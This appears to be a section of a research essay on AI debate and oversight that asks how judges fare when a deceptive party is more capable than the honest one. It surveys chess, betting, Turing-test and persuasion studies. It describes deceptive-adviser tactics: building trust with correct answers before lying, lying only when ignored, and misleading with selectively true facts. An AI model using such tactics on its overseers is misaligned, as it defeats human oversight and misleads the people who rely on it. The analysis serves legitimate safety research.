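Sending the judge to one disputed part suits a deductive argument, in which the parts combine in a known way. In the example, a judge sent to any one of the ten papers would find little wrong with it, because the mistake is counting the ten as separate evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle this problem. A critic could object that the papers share an assumption, but it would first have to notice the connection. The judge would then have to decide how much the objection should lower confidence in all ten, and experts may also disagree about that.

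Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring that agent by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer hidden connections to find. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can combine forecasts of related events. Researchers could eventually use the outcomes to check whether the agents had judged the connections correctly.

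## When the deceiver is the more capable party

A safety case built on debate needs both sides to argue close to their best. Most debate experiments also match the two sides in skill, so they can't show how well a judge would do if the liar were the better debater.

The contest could be unequal for several reasons. A developer that doesn't trust its newest model to criticise its own work might use an older, better-understood model as the critic. A person might take the honest role, or training might improve one role faster than the other.

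Few researchers have directly tested cases where the deceiver is the more capable party. The nearest evidence comes from chess, a betting game, the Turing test and research on persuasion, and in each case it matters who was stronger than whom.

### What a gap in skill could do

The rating formula that Khan and colleagues used can give a rough idea of the stakes, though the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that defending the truth is worth A = 150 rating points and that one party is G points more skilled than the other. If the stronger party lies,

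its chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

If it tells the truth and the weaker party lies, the two advantages add up, and A − G becomes −A − G.

| Stronger party's lead | Wins when lying | Wins when telling the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 150 | 50% | 85% |
| 400 | 81% | 96% |
| 800 | 98% | over 99% |

When the deceptive witness has a 150-point lead in capability, it cancels the honest witness's advantage from arguing for the truth. When the lead is 400 points, the judge is right only 19% of the time, which is worse than chance.

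The stronger party's incentive to be honest shrinks as its lead grows, but never reverses. It wins more often with the truth by 40 percentage points when the two parties are equal, 15 when it leads by 400 and 2 when it leads by 800. At a lead of 800, a model that cares only about winning would still have a small reason to be honest, but a model with some other reason to lie could do so and win almost as often.

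The example assumes that a lead in general ability brings an equal lead in debating, and that the truth advantage stays fixed. Both assumptions may be wrong. Engels and colleagues found that on some questions more capable models were hardly better debaters. Khan and colleagues found a larger truth advantage among more persuasive models, but both sides improved together, so their result can't show whether the advantage depends on the honest party's skill or the deceiver's.

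The formula also does not hold when the judge can settle the dispute exactly. A deceiver that misstates the sum of 1,024 numbers loses to any honest party that can add, no matter how capable the deceiver is. Extra skill helps a deceiver only when the judge has to rely partly on how convincing the parties are.

Researchers could estimate both the advantage of defending the truth and the gap in skill between two models by having the models debate each question twice, swapping sides the second time. Suppose the honest side wins 81% of debates when the stronger model defends the truth and 57% when the weaker one does. On the Elo scale, these rates correspond to leads of about 250 and 50 points for the honest side. The truth advantage is the average of the two leads, 150 points, and the gap in skill is half their difference, 100 points.

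### Two liars and one honest adviser

Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023) describes a test in which a weak player faced a chess computer with the help of three much stronger advisers, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The player knew about the deception but not who was honest. Ideally, the computer would always beat the unaided player and always lose to the advisers.

In the first game, the player's strength was roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, and the advisers' was up to about 1,600. The organiser, who was the honest adviser, estimated the computer's strength at 1,200–1,300. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

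That liar had planned to give good advice until the player trusted him and then betray the player, but the computer played so badly that he never got the chance. At one point he argued against a queen move that the honest adviser supported, making up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the worry was justified, so his lie had saved the player from a possibly decisive mistake.

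The honest adviser also had trouble being believed. Late in the game he recommended giving up some positional advantage to reach a simpler ending, which made the others suspicious. He wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. An honest party that withholds such advice becomes more persuasive by being less open, and the judge loses some of the best advice.

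The gap was wider in the second game. The player was new to chess and confused about how to write down moves, while the advisers all had ratings of about 1,900 on Chess.com. This time the player lost. The decisive mistake was a capture that one liar recommended and the honest adviser called a terrible blunder. The player was running short of time and made the capture at once. Yet afterwards the player was sure that the adviser who had recommended it was lying, and also identified the second liar after learning that there were two.

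So the player who misjudged the advisers won, while the one who judged them correctly lost. The winner had focused on comparing the suggested moves rather than testing the advisers, avoided risky-looking positions, and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. An overseer might likewise do better to check each proposal than to work out which system is trustworthy, at least when the overseer can recognise a good proposal.

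The beginner had less chance of doing that, because the advisers could rarely explain more than a move or two ahead. They had to argue from general principles, which made the honest adviser's suggestions harder to justify. Both sides can appeal to a principle such as keeping pieces active, but which one is right depends on details that a beginner can't follow. Here the honest adviser did find the error and point it out, but the beginner couldn't use the warning.

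Readers disagreed about whether confusion over notation had spoiled the second game. One argued that the confusion belonged in the test, since real overseers will also be confused and an expert adviser has to notice and correct their mistakes. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Neither game had a control with only honest advisers, so the result can't show which reader was right.

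The organiser ran only these two games. They illustrate how advice can fail, but two games with different players and advisers can't show how often deception succeeds or how that changes with the size of the capability gap.

### An adviser who lies only when ignored

A deceiver can also win without knowing more than its opponent. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) had two advisers compete to advise a client who bet on whether a lottery would come up black or white. Both advisers saw the same evidence, and the client saw only their recommendations. In each round the client chose one adviser to follow, then learned the result and could check both recommendations against it.

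In the mathematical version, the client gives each adviser a weight w and updates it after every round:

new weight of adviser 1 = w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²).

Here c is the probability that the adviser gave to the colour that won. The client follows whichever adviser has the larger weight.

Suppose the honest adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the rival 0.2, and the evidence gives black a 40% chance of winning. If both report 40%, the weights don't change and the client keeps ignoring the rival. Suppose the rival instead says black is certain to win. If black wins, the honest adviser's term is 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and the rival's is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. The rival's new weight is 0.61, so the client switches to the rival. If white wins, the client keeps ignoring the rival, as it would have anyway. By lying, the rival raises its chance of being the client's next choice from zero to 40%.

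Squaring the probabilities makes the client react strongly to the latest result. If the client used c instead of c², as in ordinary Bayesian updating, the honest adviser would still have a weight of 0.62 after black won. A single lucky lie would then be less likely to win the client over, though it could still do so if the two weights were already close.

Kurvers and colleagues then tested a milder version of this strategy on 802 people in seven experiments. The programmed deceiver was honest whenever the client had chosen it. When the client ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite of what the evidence suggested, with medium confidence. It never contradicted strong evidence, which kept it from making too many obvious mistakes.

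Over 20 rounds, people became more likely to choose the deceptive adviser than the honest one, although its recommendations were never more likely to be right. It also won majorities both in groups that voted anonymously and in groups that talked before deciding.

The deceiver's only advantage was that it adapted its strategy to the client, while the honest adviser reported the evidence in every round. The honest adviser also could not point out that its rival was contradicting evidence they had both seen, as it could in a debate. But a judge who chooses between AI advisers by their record on uncertain outcomes, such as forecasts, could make the same mistake as these clients.

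### Passing for human

In Turing's imitation game, too, the honest party can reply but can prove little. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators hold two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model, and say after five minutes which was the person. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogators that they were human, which was true only of the person.

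When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, so the honest witness won only 27% of these contests. In the rating formula, that puts the human about 173 points behind, even after any benefit from telling the truth. Without the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time, which puts the human about 100 points ahead. The persona instructions therefore raised the deceiver's rating relative to the human's by more than 270 points.

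Judging a deceiver's strength from a single prompt is therefore risky. A test that used only the second version of GPT-4.5 would have suggested that interrogators could usually identify the human, while a test that used only the first would have suggested that they usually could not.

The machine was the stronger party only in that it was better at seeming human in a short chat. The interrogators had no documents or calculations to check, so they had to judge by manner, which a language model can imitate very well. The result is a reason for caution about contests of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about disputes in which an honest party can point to a quotation or a faulty line of code.

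### A good record as camouflage

Most research on AI persuasion leaves out the honest party. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people meet the same adviser repeatedly. They asked students 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, any conversations were with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

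On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In some conditions, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student. In the first two experiments, this was a question the student felt unsure about. In the third experiment, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

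| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Persuaded by adviser with four right answers | Persuaded by adviser with four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't trust an adviser with a perfect record any more than one that had been wrong every time. The ten-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser, but they were slow to start choosing the opposite of what it advised. When a question has only two answers, this strategy makes an adviser that is always wrong as useful as one that is always right. In the first experiment, the bad adviser still persuaded 61% of students after four visible errors.

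Feedback also let a liar earn trust with correct answers and then exploit it. In the third experiment, an adviser that had been right four times and then lied succeeded 67% of the time when students had seen its record confirmed, compared with 38% when they hadn't. The first experiment gives a smaller example, in which advisers with four correct answers behind them persuaded students in 96% of the 24 conversations where the fifth argument was false. The liar in the first chess game had the same plan but never got to complete it. A developer that tests a model on questions with known answers, and then trusts it on the rest, gives the model the same opportunity.

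Students could tell that the consistently wrong adviser was unreliable, but not why. Those who had received feedback in the first experiment rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). Whether the adviser is mistaken or deceptive matters because a deceptive adviser can choose where to be wrong, while a mistaken one's errors may be scattered.

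Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave advisers only a limited advantage. When students were unsure of an answer, advisers were no more persuasive arguing for true answers than for false ones. On each student's first question, which students had usually answered with great confidence, advisers changed the student's mind 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing against it. This was probably because students could compare the argument with their own knowledge. An overseer would have little such knowledge on the questions that most need oversight.

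The adviser knew much more than the students and could have answered correctly if asked to, so the experiments show how people respond to a more capable deceiver when nobody contradicts it. The adviser deceived more students when it could converse with them. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while a message that only named an answer persuaded 17%.

### The same model arguing for and against the truth

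Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared truth and falsehood more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false according to the researchers' fact-checks. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

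| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the rows without an accuracy rule, neither side had a consistent advantage. But the averages don't show that large shifts favoured the truth in the first experiment, where arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points and arguing for one moved only 7% that far.

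The accuracy rule cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't promote the theory, and often argued against it instead. When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the ordinary effect by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. A judge who checked each claim separately would have missed much of this deception. An opponent could have supplied the missing context, as honest debaters did with quotations from a story.

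Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 complied in only about a fifth of conversations when told to promote conspiracy theories, and it lowered belief in them by 14 points on average. This result reflects how rarely the model complied, and doesn't show that people would have resisted it if it had tried to deceive them.

Each model in these experiments had the same ability whichever side it took, so the comparison measures the effect of truth. The results suggest that the honest side may have little or no advantage when the judge can't check claims during the conversation. In the rating example, A would then be close to zero, and even a slightly stronger deceiver would win more than half the time.

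### Skill, speed and the number of facts

Researchers can isolate the effect of a skill gap only by comparing persuaders of different strength. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), the AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts could choose the issue, research it beforehand, practise for hours and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems also raised substantially more money for charity than the canvassers did.

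The systems' main advantage was that they could present more information, faster. Experts who had used a coaching tool could tie with an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments.

This is encouraging for debate, because its rules can impose the same limits and stop either party from overwhelming the other with facts. But the tie required coaching as well as the limits. The limits also removed an advantage in speed and volume, but a deceiver might have a different advantage. If it understands a proof that its opponent can't follow, a word limit won't help the opponent find the fault.

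The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt, found hope in the experiments. He argued that if AI persuades people by giving them more facts, then what it can persuade them of will ultimately depend on what anyone can reasonably claim about reality. The conspiracy experiments cast doubt on this. When promoting conspiracy theories, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made mostly false claims (82% and 89%), yet both models raised belief substantially. People responded to what looked like facts, and they had little way to tell during the conversation which ones were real.

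### What changes when somebody can reply

A lone persuader's success rate describes what happens in a contest when the honest party contributes nothing. Suppose that a liar alone fools the judge with probability r, and that an honest opponent finds and exposes the lie with probability q. If the judge always recognises an exposed lie and otherwise reacts as if there were no opponent, the liar wins with probability

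(1 − q) × r.

If r is 48%, the rate at which the consistently wrong adviser persuaded students who received no feedback in the third experiment, an opponent who exposes 80% of lies would cut the liar's success to about 10%, while one who exposes only 20% would leave it at about 38%. A more capable deceiver could do better in two ways, by being more convincing when nobody catches it and by building lies that its opponent is less likely to catch. Experiments on lone persuaders measure only the first.

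The conspiracy experiments include something close to a reply. After a model had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, more than the 13.6 points by which the model had raised it.

The corrector had two advantages that an honest debater wouldn't have: the researchers had already told participants who was lying, and the corrector spoke last. The result shows that people can abandon a falsehood they have just accepted, which is necessary for debate to work, but not that they would do so while the liar was still arguing.

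The persuasion studies don't refute debate, because they had no opponent to answer the false arguments, and debate is meant to add one. But they weaken the argument that a judge's common sense will make up for an honest party that is too weak, because false arguments persuaded students who were unsure of an answer about as well as true ones did.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on far more capable systems

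In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated these problems for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. Irving is now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener showed how strongly he disagreed by how high he raised his hand.

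According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened with superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to pursue the goals people intend. He said he expected it to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Resolution's plans, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

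Yudkowsky's opening claim is about what institutions can manage, so a protocol that works in theory wouldn't be enough to refute it. Somebody would also have to train capable systems under that protocol, recognise the questions on which its assumptions fail, and avoid relying on it there. The second chess game is a small example of the difficulty, because the honest adviser gave the right warning and a hurried player who couldn't evaluate it still made the losing move.

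The case for Irving's optimism depends on conditions under which the judge doesn't have to be as capable as the parties. In a written comment, Irving lists stability and what he calls "A-provability" among these conditions. A-provability means that the first player, Alice, knows how to correctly answer the claims that come up in the debate.

Stability alone would be too easy to satisfy. A designer could rewrite a question as an algebraic formula whose values at many points provide plenty of independent evidence about the answer. The argument would then count as stable even if Alice couldn't work out those values. Irving therefore also requires the second condition.

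A-provability can hold despite a large gap between Alice and the judge, and even when her opponent is more capable than she is, as long as she can still answer. It fails when the only system that can answer the questions correctly is the one with an incentive to lie. A developer that puts an older, more trusted model in the honest role may run into this problem on the very questions it built the newer model to answer.
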